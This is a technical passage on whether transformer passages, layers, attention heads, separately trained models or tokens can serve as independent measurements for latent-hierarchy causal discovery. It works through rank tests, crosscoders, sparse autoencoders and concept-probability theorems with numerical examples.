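In simulations with hierarchies, the method's estimates correlated with the true latent variables at 0.77 to 0.90, more strongly than those of nine other methods. Li and colleagues also tested it on real weather and human motion data, but not on text. Nobody knew the true hierarchy behind the real data, so they scored the quality of newly generated series instead.

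### Running passages separately

To remove the dependence that attention creates, an analyst can divide a document into passages and run each through the model separately. Each passage then supplies one observed variable, either the vector at its last position or the average vector over its positions. Blocking attention between passages in a single run has nearly the same effect.

Tokens in one passage can no longer influence another passage's vector. The passages share the model's weights, but the weights are the same for every document, so they create no correlation between the vectors. Kong and colleagues used the same safeguard in their handwritten-digit experiment.

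Suppose the document is a long article about volcanoes. Its passages share a topic, language, author, level of difficulty and probably some formatting. They differ in content, since one might describe an eruption in Iceland and another the chemistry of lava. They also differ in their exact wording and in where the analyst cut them off. A cut in the middle of a sentence can matter a lot if the vector is taken from the last position, because that vector mainly serves to predict the next word. Averaging over positions or cutting at paragraph breaks reduces this effect.

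The passages still depend on one another, because the author wrote the second with the first in mind. If the first introduces a geologist called Jónsdóttir, the second may mention her again. An analyst with only two passages could count her name as part of what they share, but when there are more passages, a name that recurs in only some of them acts as another latent variable with its own pattern of children. Leaving a gap between passages would reduce this dependence, particularly where a sentence or quotation crosses the boundary, but wouldn't remove it.

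Separate passes also change what the analyst is studying, because the vectors then describe how the model represents isolated passages, which may differ from how it represents them in context. If a passage begins "She disagreed", for example, the model has no earlier text from which to identify who disagreed, whereas in a pass over the full document, attention could retrieve that information.

Information conservation is possible here because each passage supplies a large block of numbers. But an analyst would need to check that it holds, since passages on one topic can differ in a great many ways.

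### What two halves of a document reveal

The theorem in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models* (Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu, 2020) uses the two halves of a document as separate views. It assumes a topic model, in which each document has a mixture of topics and every word is drawn independently given that mixture. The two halves are therefore independent given the document's topic mixture.

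The method trains a classifier to distinguish real documents from fake ones made by joining the first half of one document to the second half of another. An ideal classifier's odds show how much more often two halves occur together than they would by chance.

In the simplest case, each document has only one topic, and the odds for halves x and x′ are the sum, over topics k, of P(k | x)P(k | x′)/P(k). Suppose the two topics, cookery and sport, are equally common, and the first half is 90% likely to be about cookery. If the second half is also 90% likely to be about cookery, the odds are (0.81 + 0.01)/0.5 = 1.64. If the second half is instead 90% likely to be about sport, the odds are (0.09 + 0.09)/0.5 = 0.36.

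The odds are a linear function of the topic probabilities for x, so an analyst can solve for those probabilities without topic labels by comparing x with enough different second halves. A table of odds for many pairs of halves has a rank no higher than the number of topics. This method is therefore related to the rank test, but it also works for discrete and nonlinear data.

Tosh and colleagues point out that this argument requires only that the two halves be independent given the topic. It therefore also applies to vectors from separate passes, as long as the passages meet that condition. If a document mixes several topics, the theorem requires each topic to have an anchor word, which occurs only in that topic. It then recovers the averages, given the first half, of the topic proportions, their squares and other polynomials in them.

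The result describes what one half reveals about the topics, which may not be enough to determine them with certainty. It treats the topics as a flat list and does not identify links between them.

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, replace the topic model with a weaker assumption called redundancy. Two views are redundant for some label, such as a document's subject, if either view predicts it nearly as well as both together. They prove that a linear function of the learned representation then predicts the label nearly as well as both views. If using either view alone raises squared error by 0.01 compared with using both, this linear function raises it by at most (√0.01 + √0.01)² = 0.04, plus a term that shrinks as the representation grows.

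This assumption tolerates some dependence between passages, so it's more realistic for ordinary text. It guarantees good predictions but doesn't identify causes. Tosh and colleagues note that some hidden variable always makes two views independent, because the pair of views itself does this. So finding such a variable is informative only if it is much simpler than the passages.

### From two passages to several levels

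Four passages can support a small hierarchy of latent variables, while two can support only a single one. Suppose an analyst takes two passages from each of two chapters in every book of a large collection and runs each passage through the transformer separately. The lower-level latent variables would be what the two passages from each chapter share, and the higher-level variable would be what the two chapters share.

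If the relations are linear, the book-level content has 10 dimensions, and each chapter variable has 30, then the covariance matrix between the two chapters' passages has rank 10. Splitting the passages instead into two groups that each contain one passage from each chapter gives a covariance matrix between the groups of rank 60. This difference in rank would reveal the two levels.

The chapter variable can include a character who appears in both passages of one chapter, but a letter quoted in one passage of each chapter is a problem. It connects those two passages, so it adds to the rank between the chapters as if the whole book shared it, even though it doesn't affect the other passages.

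Text from a language model can avoid such connections. An experimenter could have a model write a book summary, sample two chapter outlines independently from that summary, and then sample two passages independently from each outline. Each step would use only the text one level up, so passages from the same outline would be independent given that outline. The experimenter could then run each passage through the model without the outline or summary. However, the hierarchy would come from the experimenter's design, as it did with the cropped and rotated digits. Recovering it would confirm that the passages work as indicators, but would reveal little about how the model arranges its own concepts.

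## Can layers, attention heads or separately trained models serve as separate measurements?

An analyst can get several vectors by running different passages separately, but a single text also yields several. A transformer computes one vector per layer, each attention head and MLP layer has its own output, and a second model would produce its own representation of the same text. These vectors are easy to collect and look like repeated measurements of one thing.

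### Later layers gain no noise of their own

Write h(t, l) for the vector at position t after layer l, where "layer" means one attention layer and the MLP layer that follows it. The next layer computes

h(t, l+1) = h(t, l) + Fₗ(h(1, l), …, h(t, l))

The first term is the skip connection, which carries the old vector forward unchanged. Fₗ is everything the attention and MLP layers add. It depends on the vectors at positions 1 to t because attention reads from all of them.

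After training, Fₗ is a fixed function with no random input, so the vectors at all positions in one layer determine the vectors at every later layer. Layers therefore fail two points on the checklist, because later layers have no noise of their own and earlier layers are not leaves. Dropping every layer that affects another would leave only the last layer, which is a single indicator.

One layer's vector at position 9 doesn't determine the next layer's vector at that position, because attention also adds information from positions 1 to 8. This can make the later layer seem to have its own noise, but every layer draws on those same eight tokens, so the apparent noise is shared between layers.

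### How the skip connection hides a latent variable

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, h = (z + e₁, z + e₂), where z is a latent variable and e₁ and e₂ are noise. All three are independent and have variance 1. A true second measurement would be (z + e₃, z + e₄), with fresh noise. A layer that adds nothing would instead pass on a copy of h. The covariances with h are:

| | Second measurement, 1st number | Second measurement, 2nd number | Copy, 1st number | Copy, 2nd number |
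|---|---|---|---|---|
| z + e₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| z + e₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second measurement gives a determinant of 0 and a rank of 1, which correctly indicates one latent variable. The copy gives a determinant of 3 and a rank of 2, the highest rank possible with two coordinates, so the test doesn't detect the single cause z. Similarly, if every direction of a 768-number stream has some noise, a copied layer gives rank 768 whether the text has one hidden cause or a hundred.

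Real layers add something to the residual stream, but this rarely helps. If the addition is linear, Fₗ = Wh, the new vector is (I + W)h, and the rank stays at 2 unless I + W is singular, in which case the layer discards a direction.

A layer that does discard a direction can give the correct rank for a reason unrelated to z. If it replaces both numbers with their average, all four covariances are 1.5 and the rank is 1, which is correct. But if we remove z and feed the same layer pure noise, (e₁, e₂), all four covariances are 0.5 and the rank is still 1. The rank here is the number of distinct values the layer passes on, whatever the input.

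Adding random noise to the later layer doesn't fix this either. The added noise is independent of h, so it doesn't change any of the four covariances, and the determinant is still 3. The copy would have noise of its own but still contain e₁ and e₂.

Another idea is to subtract from a layer whatever the earlier layer predicts. *ReSAE* (2026) does this to intervene on several layers at once without compounding errors. It fits an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) from each chosen layer to the next, then trains an SAE on the remainder.

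The subtraction removes too much for a rank test. Least squares leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the predictor, apart from a small effect of the ridge penalty that *ReSAE* uses, so a linear test between the two would find no latent variables. This would happen even with a true second measurement. The best linear prediction of z + e₃ from h is (h₁ + h₂)/3, and the remainder has zero covariance with h, even though z affects both.

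### Why exact relations break faithfulness

Many methods of causal discovery assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects the graph. This assumption can fail by coincidence. Suppose X affects Z directly with strength c, and also through Y with strength ab. If ab + c happens to be zero, the two effects cancel and X looks unrelated to Z. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) calls such cases very rare.

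Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* that exact relations, where one variable is a function of others with no noise, always violate faithfulness.

Take the chain X → Y → Z, where Y = f(X) exactly and Z has noise. In a transformer, X could be the vectors at layer 5 for all positions, Y those at layer 6, and Z the next word, which the model samples at random from its predictions. Y is a constant once we know X, and a constant is independent of everything. So Y and Z are independent given X, although the graph has an arrow from Y to Z.

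This causes errors in the PC algorithm, a standard method that starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link when conditioning on other variables makes the pair independent. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) works through the chain. The algorithm correctly deletes the link between X and Z, because Y separates them. It also wrongly deletes the link between Y and Z, which leaves the next word with no causes.

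Prashant and colleagues' argument that misleading coincidences have probability zero does not apply here, because a transformer has, by design, exactly zero noise between layers.

### What can still be recovered

One response is to change the rule for reading independences from a graph. The usual rule checks whether a set of known variables blocks every path between two others. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) explains a modified rule, D-separation (with a capital D), which first adds every variable that the known ones determine. In the chain, knowing X means knowing Y as well, so D-separation correctly predicts the extra independence. But it starts from a known graph, and an analyst with only the data needs to infer the graph.

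Li, Dai and colleagues study an exhaustive search that scores every possible graph, rewarding fit and penalising links. They show that it finds the true graph, or one that implies the same independences, if every other graph that fits needs more links.

For example, this works when body mass index, an exact function of weight and height, is the only one of the three that directly affects blood pressure. The correct graph links blood pressure to the index with one arrow, so it is sparser than a graph that links blood pressure to weight and height with two.

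A stack of layers has no such advantage. In the chain, we could link the next word to layer 6, which is correct, or to layer 5, which is wrong. Both graphs have two links and fit the data, so the search can't determine which layer is closer to the output.

Li, Dai and colleagues also offer a faster version that restricts the exhaustive search to the variables in exact relations and their neighbours, but in a stack of layers that includes every variable. A more basic limitation is that they assume there are no hidden common causes, which latent hierarchy theorems are used to find.

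In *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) allow both hidden common causes and exact relations, and believe their result is the first to do so. In their linear model, independent sources feed the observed variables, and a source that feeds several of them acts as a hidden common cause. If the analyst can separate the sources, for example because they are non-Gaussian, then under further conditions on which variables contain which sources, the data determine the graph among the observed variables and their links to the sources.

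In this model, relations can be exact as long as every effect contains at least one source that its direct cause lacks. For example, a variable x₃ can be an exact function of x₁ and x₂ together if each supplies a source that the other lacks.

If we treat the tokens of a text as the sources, the first attention layer meets this requirement. The vector at position 9 contains only token 9 before that layer and tokens 1 to 9 after it. Later layers bring no new tokens to that position, so they don't meet the requirement. Yang and colleagues note that when there are only two variables and one is an exact function of the other, observations can't reveal which is the cause.

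Exact relations between variables cause fewer problems when those variables are in the same block. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that faithfulness can fail among a vector's components and still hold between vectors. An analyst with separate passages could therefore join all the layers' vectors for each passage into one block. This might capture information that no single layer's vector contains at the chosen position, but it wouldn't increase the number of indicators.

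### Features that persist across layers

Features often persist across many layers, and researchers have built tools to avoid counting them repeatedly. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reads the vectors from several layers, encodes them as one list of activations, and reconstructs every layer from that list. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note they describe as preliminary. In their hypothetical example, three features persist through a model, and separate SAEs at each layer would list them as 13 latents, while an ideal crosscoder would list them as three.

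Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. It had a substantially lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, which shows that much of what one layer contains also appears in others. Most crosscoder latents were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side, and many remained substantial across most of the model. Their directions drifted from layer to layer, though less than chance would predict. The researchers conclude that layers do more than pass these features along.

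This drift changes little for a latent hierarchy theorem. A layer that rotates a feature into a new direction still computes it from the old vector, including its noise, and an invertible change within a block doesn't affect the rank.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) got less clear-cut results with a different method. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, they trained a single SAE on the vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. They expected an SAE latent to switch on at some layer and stay on.

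Over 10 million tokens, individual SAE latents were active at many layers. The variance of the layer number at which a single latent was active averaged 54 to 88% of the variance across all latents. On a single token, however, it was only about 1 to 10% of that latent's own variance over all tokens. A typical latent might therefore be active at layer 3 on one token and at layer 9 on another, but not at the layers in between on either token.

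The two methods define persistence differently. The multi-layer SAE has one direction per latent for all layers, so a feature whose direction drifts may activate different latents at different layers. A crosscoder lets the direction change and only requires the activation to stay the same. Drift probably explains part of the disagreement, but Lawson and colleagues' findings stayed qualitatively similar when they translated each layer into a basis closer to the final layer's. Their SAE also keeps only the 32 largest activations per vector, so a latent can drop out because others have grown.

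Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested which layers a crosscoder latent depends on by feeding crosscoders the vectors from eight layers, setting one layer at a time to zero, and recording how much each latent's activation changed. They then divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest, which gives 1 if only one layer matters and 8 if all matter equally. The average for a standard crosscoder on Pythia-410M was about 2, while the same calculation on the sizes of the weights that rebuild each layer gave more than 7. On average, then, a latent in this crosscoder helps to rebuild nearly all the layers but takes its value from about two.

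Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure of the training method, but one would also expect it if the layers are near-copies, because one or two of them would then be enough. If the layers were eight independent measurements of equal quality, the best estimate would use all eight, because averaging cancels noise.

Results from their improved design fit this reading. Tying each latent's weights together across layers greatly reduced reconstruction error, but the latents still relied on about two layers. That number doubled only when training also hid each layer at random 5% of the time, so that the crosscoder had to reconstruct the missing layer from the others. Hiding layers made reconstruction slightly worse.

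In the examples given, the latents that used many layers were more meaningful. One that responded to US states and cities scored 6.9, and one that responded to digits scored 1.0. So persistence may help in choosing which SAE latents to study.

A latent that stays active across layers isn't independently confirmed at each one. If a model reads "Jaguar" as an animal in a sentence about cars, the skip connection can carry the mistake through ten layers, and an "animal" latent would then be active at all ten. Averaging 18 independent measurements with noise variance 1 would reduce the variance to about 0.06, whereas averaging 18 copies of one measurement would leave it at 1.

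### Attention heads and MLP outputs as blocks

Each head in an attention layer reads selectively from the current and earlier positions and adds its own output to the stream. The smallest GPT-2 model has twelve attention layers with twelve heads each. Together with the MLP layers, they produce 156 outputs per token, each of which could be one block. The architecture separates these outputs, and heads in the same layer can't affect each other, so heads are better candidates than whole layers.

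Whether they also have separate noise depends on what they read. Suppose the stream contains four numbers, each equal to z plus its own noise. If one head copies the first two and another copies the last two, all four covariances between their outputs are 1. The rank is 1 and the heads are good indicators. If the second head copies the second and third numbers instead, the covariances become:

| | 2nd number | 3rd number |
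|---|---|---|
| 1st number | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd number | 2 | 1 |

The determinant is −1, so the test counts two latent variables. One overlapping number is enough to cause this error, and ordinary training doesn't discourage heads from reading overlapping parts of the stream.

Heads that read different parts of a token's vector can still share noise. At the embedding layer, all the vector's coordinates come from the same word, so an unusual word affects every part at once. Two heads would have more separate inputs if they attended to different words, but the views would then be token positions, which depend on each other.

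In GPT-2, an MLP's output adds a further problem because it is partly an effect of the outputs of the attention heads in the same layer, which write to the stream before the MLP reads it.

The outputs of different components differ in content. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that SAEs captured different features depending on whether they were trained on a layer's attention output, its MLP output or the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP layer together with that layer's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups: those found only in the stream, those found in both, and those the layer had newly computed. But these differences don't establish that the outputs are separate measurements, because two functions of the same input can differ greatly in content and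 still share all their noise.

Lindsey and colleagues report anecdotally that the newly computed latents often represent something more abstract than their inputs. For example, one latent responded to words that indicate uniqueness, while its inputs responded to particular words such as "special" and "exceptional". This computation runs from the specific to the general, but the arrows in a latent hierarchy run from the general to the specific, as from "animal" to "cat". Many arrows in a correct causal graph of the model's components would therefore point the opposite way from those in the concept hierarchy the analyst hoped to find.

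### Separately trained models

Two separately trained models aren't connected, so neither one's activations can affect the other's. They start from different random weights and often learn from different data. If we give both the same document, their activation vectors might seem to be independent measurements of its content.

Separately trained models are difficult to treat as separate measurements because each document is one sample in this analysis, and a trained model's weights are the same for every document. Random initialization therefore adds no variation across documents. All the variation comes from the text, which both models read. If the text supplies (z + e₁, z + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ reflect the author's choice of words, and each model stores an invertible transformation of these numbers, the rank between the models is 2, the same as in the skip-connection case.

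Recent evidence suggests that models keep much of a text's wording, so they probably don't avoid this problem by keeping only the topic. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, mapped activations from five language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo, into one shared space. They then compared a text's activation in one model with the activations of 3,600 texts in another. The closest match was the same text in 99.6 to 100% of cases. If the models had shared only the topic, the search would often have returned a different text on that topic.

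The task was harder with a pool of 3,600 texts from outside the training material. The pool contained nine sets of 400 texts on themes such as toxicity and sentiment. Many texts within a set are similar, and the exact text came first in 61 to 79% of cases.

These figures may overstate how similar the models are, because training rewarded the mapping for matching identical texts. A preliminary check by Kim and colleagues is more convincing because it used no such reward. They fitted a linear map from each candidate model to one version of Llama, and for the models they kept, the map found the right text among 4,096 at least 90% of the time.

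For the rejected models, the figure was 5% or less. That doesn't make them independent measurements, because they process the same text, and a linear map can fail when a model stores the same details in a different form. A linear rank test might then miss shared noise that a nonlinear method could still detect.

Kim and colleagues also translated an activation from one model and passed it to the upper layers of another, which then predicted the next token. This prediction matched the second model's usual one 72 to 88% of the time. Predicting an exact token usually takes more information than the topic alone, so this too suggests that wording survives the translation.

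Other work looks for features that different models share. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits one SAE to several models at once. Kim and colleagues trained a similar SAE on their shared space, with 32,768 latents and 32 active at a time. For the same text, two models' active latents had a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members) of about 0.60, which means about 24 of the 32 were in common. The overlap expected by chance was 0.001.

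Part of this agreement comes from using one dictionary on activations already aligned by training. Paulo and Belrose found that separately trained SAEs often disagree even on a single model. Even perfect agreement would only show that the models respond to the same things in the text, including its accidental details.

A hierarchy over models might also describe the models instead of their concepts. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes and looked for groups of layers that tended to share features. The early layers of all three models formed one group, and the later layers formed another. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a third group, and those of the two larger models formed a fourth. An analyst who used these thirty layers as indicators could easily recover a tree that groups layers by depth and model size.

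Related models are even more similar. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from, only four to five thousand of a million crosscoder latents were specific to each version.

Comparing models can still help an analyst discard SAE latents that reflect one model's quirks. But to get separate noise, the analyst would have to give each model a different passage. The noise would then be separate because the passages differ, so the analyst could use a single model for all of them.

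## Should the text be the observed data and the residual stream an estimate?

Vectors from different layers, heads and models fail as separate measurements because trained networks compute all of them from the same tokens. An analyst could instead use the tokens as indicators. On this view, hidden causes such as a topic or a writer's intention produce the tokens, which are the observed variables, and the network then computes the residual stream from the tokens.

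Questionnaires have the same division between observed data and estimate. A psychologist who adds up six answers about extraversion gets a score, which may be a better guide to the trait than any single answer. But the six answers fully determine the score, so it is not an additional observation.

Tokens fit the checklist fairly well. The tokenizer separates them before the analysis begins, and a writer's choice among synonyms gives each token some noise of its own. However, tokens aren't always leaves, since writers choose each word based partly on the earlier ones. Most tokens also have more than one parent, because topic, grammar and language all affect which word appears.

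### Two words and one topic

Suppose a text is about either cookery or sport, with equal probability, and contains two words, each of which is "pan" or "ball". In a cookery text each word is "pan" 80% of the time, and in a sports text 20% of the time. The words are independent given the topic. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of cookery after both words are:

log [P(cookery | w₁, w₂) / P(sport | w₁, w₂)] = e₁ + e₂

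Each e is the evidence from one word, which is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, for "pan" and −1.39 for "ball". Two occurrences of "pan" give log odds of 2.77, or a 94% probability of cookery, while one of each word gives log odds of zero, or a 50% probability.

A network that predicts the next word well has to compute this sum or something equivalent. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream holds it. That coordinate is not a third indicator of the topic, even though it correlates with the topic and with both words. A third indicator would have to be independent of the two words once we know the topic, but we can work out the second word from this coordinate and the first word.

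If "pan" is coded as 1 and "ball" as −1, the coordinate in these units is L = w₁ + w₂. The covariance of the two words is 0.36, and the covariance of L with each word is 1.36. If L and the two words were all indicators of one latent variable, that variable would account for 1.36 × 1.36 / 0.36, or about 5.14, of L's variance. But L's total variance is only 2.72, so its noise would need a variance of −2.42, which is impossible.

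The error is harder to notice when the text has more words. Suppose it has two later words, w₃ and w₄, which L does not include. The determinant for {w₁, L} against {w₃, w₄} is zero, but for {w₁, w₃} against {L, w₄} it is 0.23. A rank test would therefore put w₁ and L under a latent variable of their own, although the text has only one topic.

L can still replace the words it summarises. It is independent of the later words given the topic, so L, w₃, w₄ and a fifth word satisfy every tetrad condition. So an activation can be an indicator if no other indicator depends on the same words. For this reason, vectors from separately run passages are better candidates than vectors from one run.

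### Probabilities of hidden states in the residual stream

The topic in this example stays fixed, but a text's hidden causes can also change as it goes on. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves among hidden states and emits a token at each move. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on tokens from such models to test whether the networks would represent the probabilities of the hidden states.

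An observer who knows the rules of the system can keep a list η of these probabilities and update it after each token x:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the system in state i emits x and moves to state j. The denominator, where **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

For example, one of their systems repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random digit comes next. If the observer instead sees 1 and then 0, the next digit could equally be the cycle's 0 or its 1. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 only in the first case. The observer's beliefs therefore differ between the two cases, even though they give the same next-token prediction.

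In the first experiment, the system had three hidden states and the optimal beliefs formed a fractal pattern inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the transformer's 64-dimensional final-layer vectors to the three probabilities in each belief, and the fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression hadn't forced the data into that shape.

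The second system emits two random digits and then a digit that depends on whether they match. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its state, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A linear map could not recover these beliefs well from the final layer, but it could from the joined vectors of all layers. Distances between beliefs in that representation matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network kept information about later tokens but dropped some of it before the output.

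This second system also shows that an analyst who uses single tokens as indicators can miss a hidden cause. No two of its tokens correlate, so a covariance test between any groups of single tokens finds rank 0 and detects no hidden cause. The analyst would need to look at the joint probabilities of three or more tokens.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) extends this account to attention, which it interprets as moving information between beliefs to build the predicted geometry. It also cites work that found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which process tokens one at a time. Agreement between such different architectures suggests that the geometry comes from the prediction problem, as we would expect if the residual stream is an estimate.

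But these systems are chains of states in time, with no levels above them. The regression also needed the true beliefs as labels, which nobody has for ordinary text.

### Log probabilities of concepts in the final layer

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive a similar result for text whose generator is unknown. In their model, concepts are discrete latent variables with any causal links among them. The context x and the next token y are independent given the full combination of concept values c:

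p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

They conclude that the final-layer vector f(x) of a well-trained model is approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The square brackets contain the log probability of each possible combination of concept values, given the context. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. In this formula, the text is the data and the activation is a function of it. The text doesn't have to determine the concepts exactly.

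The proof starts from the model's output step, which scores each token y by taking the dot product of f(x) and a fixed vector for that token. The difference between two tokens' scores is the log ratio of their probabilities. If f(x) has d numbers, d + 1 reference tokens give d such differences. These score differences determine f(x) if the corresponding differences between the tokens' vectors are linearly independent, which Liu, Gong and colleagues call the diversity condition.

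Bayes' rule then splits each log ratio into three parts. The first is a weighted sum of the concept log probabilities, where the weights p(c | yⱼ) − p(c | y₀) are the differences between the concept probabilities given two reference tokens. The second doesn't depend on the context and goes into b. The third is a remainder, which must be small for the formula to hold.

Three further conditions are meant to keep it small:

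1. The context and next token together nearly determine the concepts.
2. Any two reference tokens give nearly the same probabilities for the concepts, and the match must improve as the concepts become more certain.
3. Within a given context, swapping one reference token for another barely changes the log probability of any relevant combination of concepts.

The second condition works against the result, because tokens that reveal the same things about the concepts have weights near zero. The cookery example shows the effect. Suppose the next word is again "pan" or "ball" with the same 80% and 20% probabilities. Then p(cookery | pan) − p(cookery | ball) is 0.6, so the formula predicts that their scores differ by 0.6 times the log odds of cookery. We can compare this with the true log ratio:

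| Words so far | Probability of cookery | Log odds | Predicted difference | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pan | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| pan, pan | 0.94 | 2.77 | 1.66 | 1.18 |
| pan, pan, pan | 0.98 | 4.16 | 2.50 | 1.33 |

The true difference can't exceed 1.39, because even in a text that is certainly about cookery, a fifth of the words are "ball". The log odds have no such limit, so the prediction gets worse as the topic becomes more certain. In this example, the true difference is closer to a linear function of the probability than of the log odds, which fits Shai and colleagues' results.

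To move towards the second condition, suppose the next word is "pan" 53% of the time in cookery texts and 47% in sports texts. After three occurrences of "pan", the predicted difference is 0.25 and the true one is 0.12. The error has shrunk from 1.17 to 0.13, mainly because the true difference is smaller, but the prediction is still about twice the true value.

This matters less if the goal is only to find the direction that represents a concept. The score difference still rises steadily with the probability of cookery, so a linear classifier could separate the two topics. The wrong scale is also harmless in Kong and colleagues' 2023 theorem, as it was for SAE latents.

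Liu, Gong and colleagues' test on real models also concerns directions. They used 27 concepts with matched word pairs, such as "actor" and "actress" for male and female. For each concept, they computed the difference between the paired words' representations and trained a linear classifier on the same words. The theory predicts that each difference aligns with its own concept's classifier and not with the others. The prediction held approximately in models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek families.

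The result supports linear directions but is weak evidence for log probabilities in particular. Both quantities come from the same words, so some alignment is expected. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of about 0.02, so low cosines for mismatched concepts are expected too.

Even if the formula were exact, an analyst couldn't simply invert it. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, far more than the number of entries in f(x). Finding the probability of one concept would also require adding up the probabilities of all combinations that contain it, which no linear map of their logarithms can do in general.

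### From combinations to single concepts

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, replace the long list of combinations with a list of separate concepts z₁ to z_ℓ:

f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

For twenty yes-or-no concepts, the list now has 40 entries. This requires the stronger assumption that the context alone nearly determines every concept. The probability of a combination is then close to the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The new formula follows from the old one by a linear step.

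The product is a good approximation for likely combinations but can be poor for unlikely ones. Suppose two concepts always occur together, and the context makes both 99% likely. The probability that both are absent is 0.01, but the product gives 0.0001. The natural logs are −4.6 and −9.2. Such strong dependence is common in a hierarchy, since "cat" doesn't occur without "animal".

Concept Component Analysis, or ConCA, tries to undo the mixing by A without labels. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the numbers it computes are meant to be log probabilities, so zero means a concept is certain and a large negative number means it is almost certainly absent. Liu, Gao and colleagues therefore use a linear encoder, then a normalisation step, and apply the sparsity penalty to an approximate exponential of the numbers.

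They trained ConCA and several SAEs on final-layer vectors for 200 million tokens, with 32,768 units each. For evaluation, they used the same 27 concepts and trained a linear classifier for each as an estimate of its log probability. They then matched each concept to a unit and averaged the correlations between them:

| Model | ConCA, LayerNorm | ConCA, BatchNorm | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
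| Pythia-2.8b | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-1b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

ConCA can use either LayerNorm or BatchNorm to rescale the numbers during training. Both versions follow the theory equally, but only the LayerNorm version clearly beats the best SAE, so much of the gain depends on a choice that the theorem doesn't determine. In a separate test on Pythia-70m, limiting the activations made it possible to use the exact exponential, which gave a correlation of about 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the approximation.

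The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the evaluation picks the best matches from thousands of units, and some concepts have very few word pairs (only four for the contrast between pronouns and possessives). ConCA also scored higher than the SAEs on a second set of 23 concepts, including sentiment and politeness.

Liu, Gao and colleagues tested the near-certainty assumption by measuring a classifier's uncertainty about each of the 27 concepts. In the two larger Pythia models, this uncertainty was mostly below 0.15 bits, out of a maximum of 1. But the inputs were single words such as "accepted", which show their verb form. The topic or tone of a half-finished sentence can be unclear, and the theorem needs near-certainty about all concepts at once.

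For a hierarchy, it matters more whether ConCA's units could replace the words they summarise as indicators. Units at one token position all depend on the same context, so they have the same shared-noise problem as SAE latents. Liu, Gao and colleagues also point out that their theorem identifies the concepts only up to a linear mixture. Separating the concepts relies on sparsity, and it isn't known whether A meets the conditions for sparsity to give a unique answer.

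### Rank conditions on the tokens of a reasoning trace

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a hierarchy theorem directly to the text. Its observed variables are the tokens of a reasoning trace, the working a language model writes before its answer. The latent variables are discrete choices at several levels. Some determine which skill is used, such as substitution, and others determine which earlier result the next step will use.

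Tokens are categories, so the test uses tables of joint probabilities instead of covariances. Suppose each of two words is "pan", "serve" or "ball", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in cookery texts and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in sports texts. If the topics are equally common and the words are independent given the topic, the joint probabilities are:

| | pan | serve | ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| pan | 0.185 | 0.105 | 0.060 |
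| serve | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.105 |
| ball | 0.060 | 0.105 | 0.185 |

The top and bottom rows add up to 7/3 of the middle row, so the rank is 2. Each topic contributes a table of rank 1, because the words are independent within a topic. The rank is therefore the number of possible states of the latent variable, whereas the rank of a covariance matrix is the number of latent dimensions. Kong, Liu and colleagues use the nonnegative rank, which is the smallest number of nonnegative rank-1 tables that add up to the full table.

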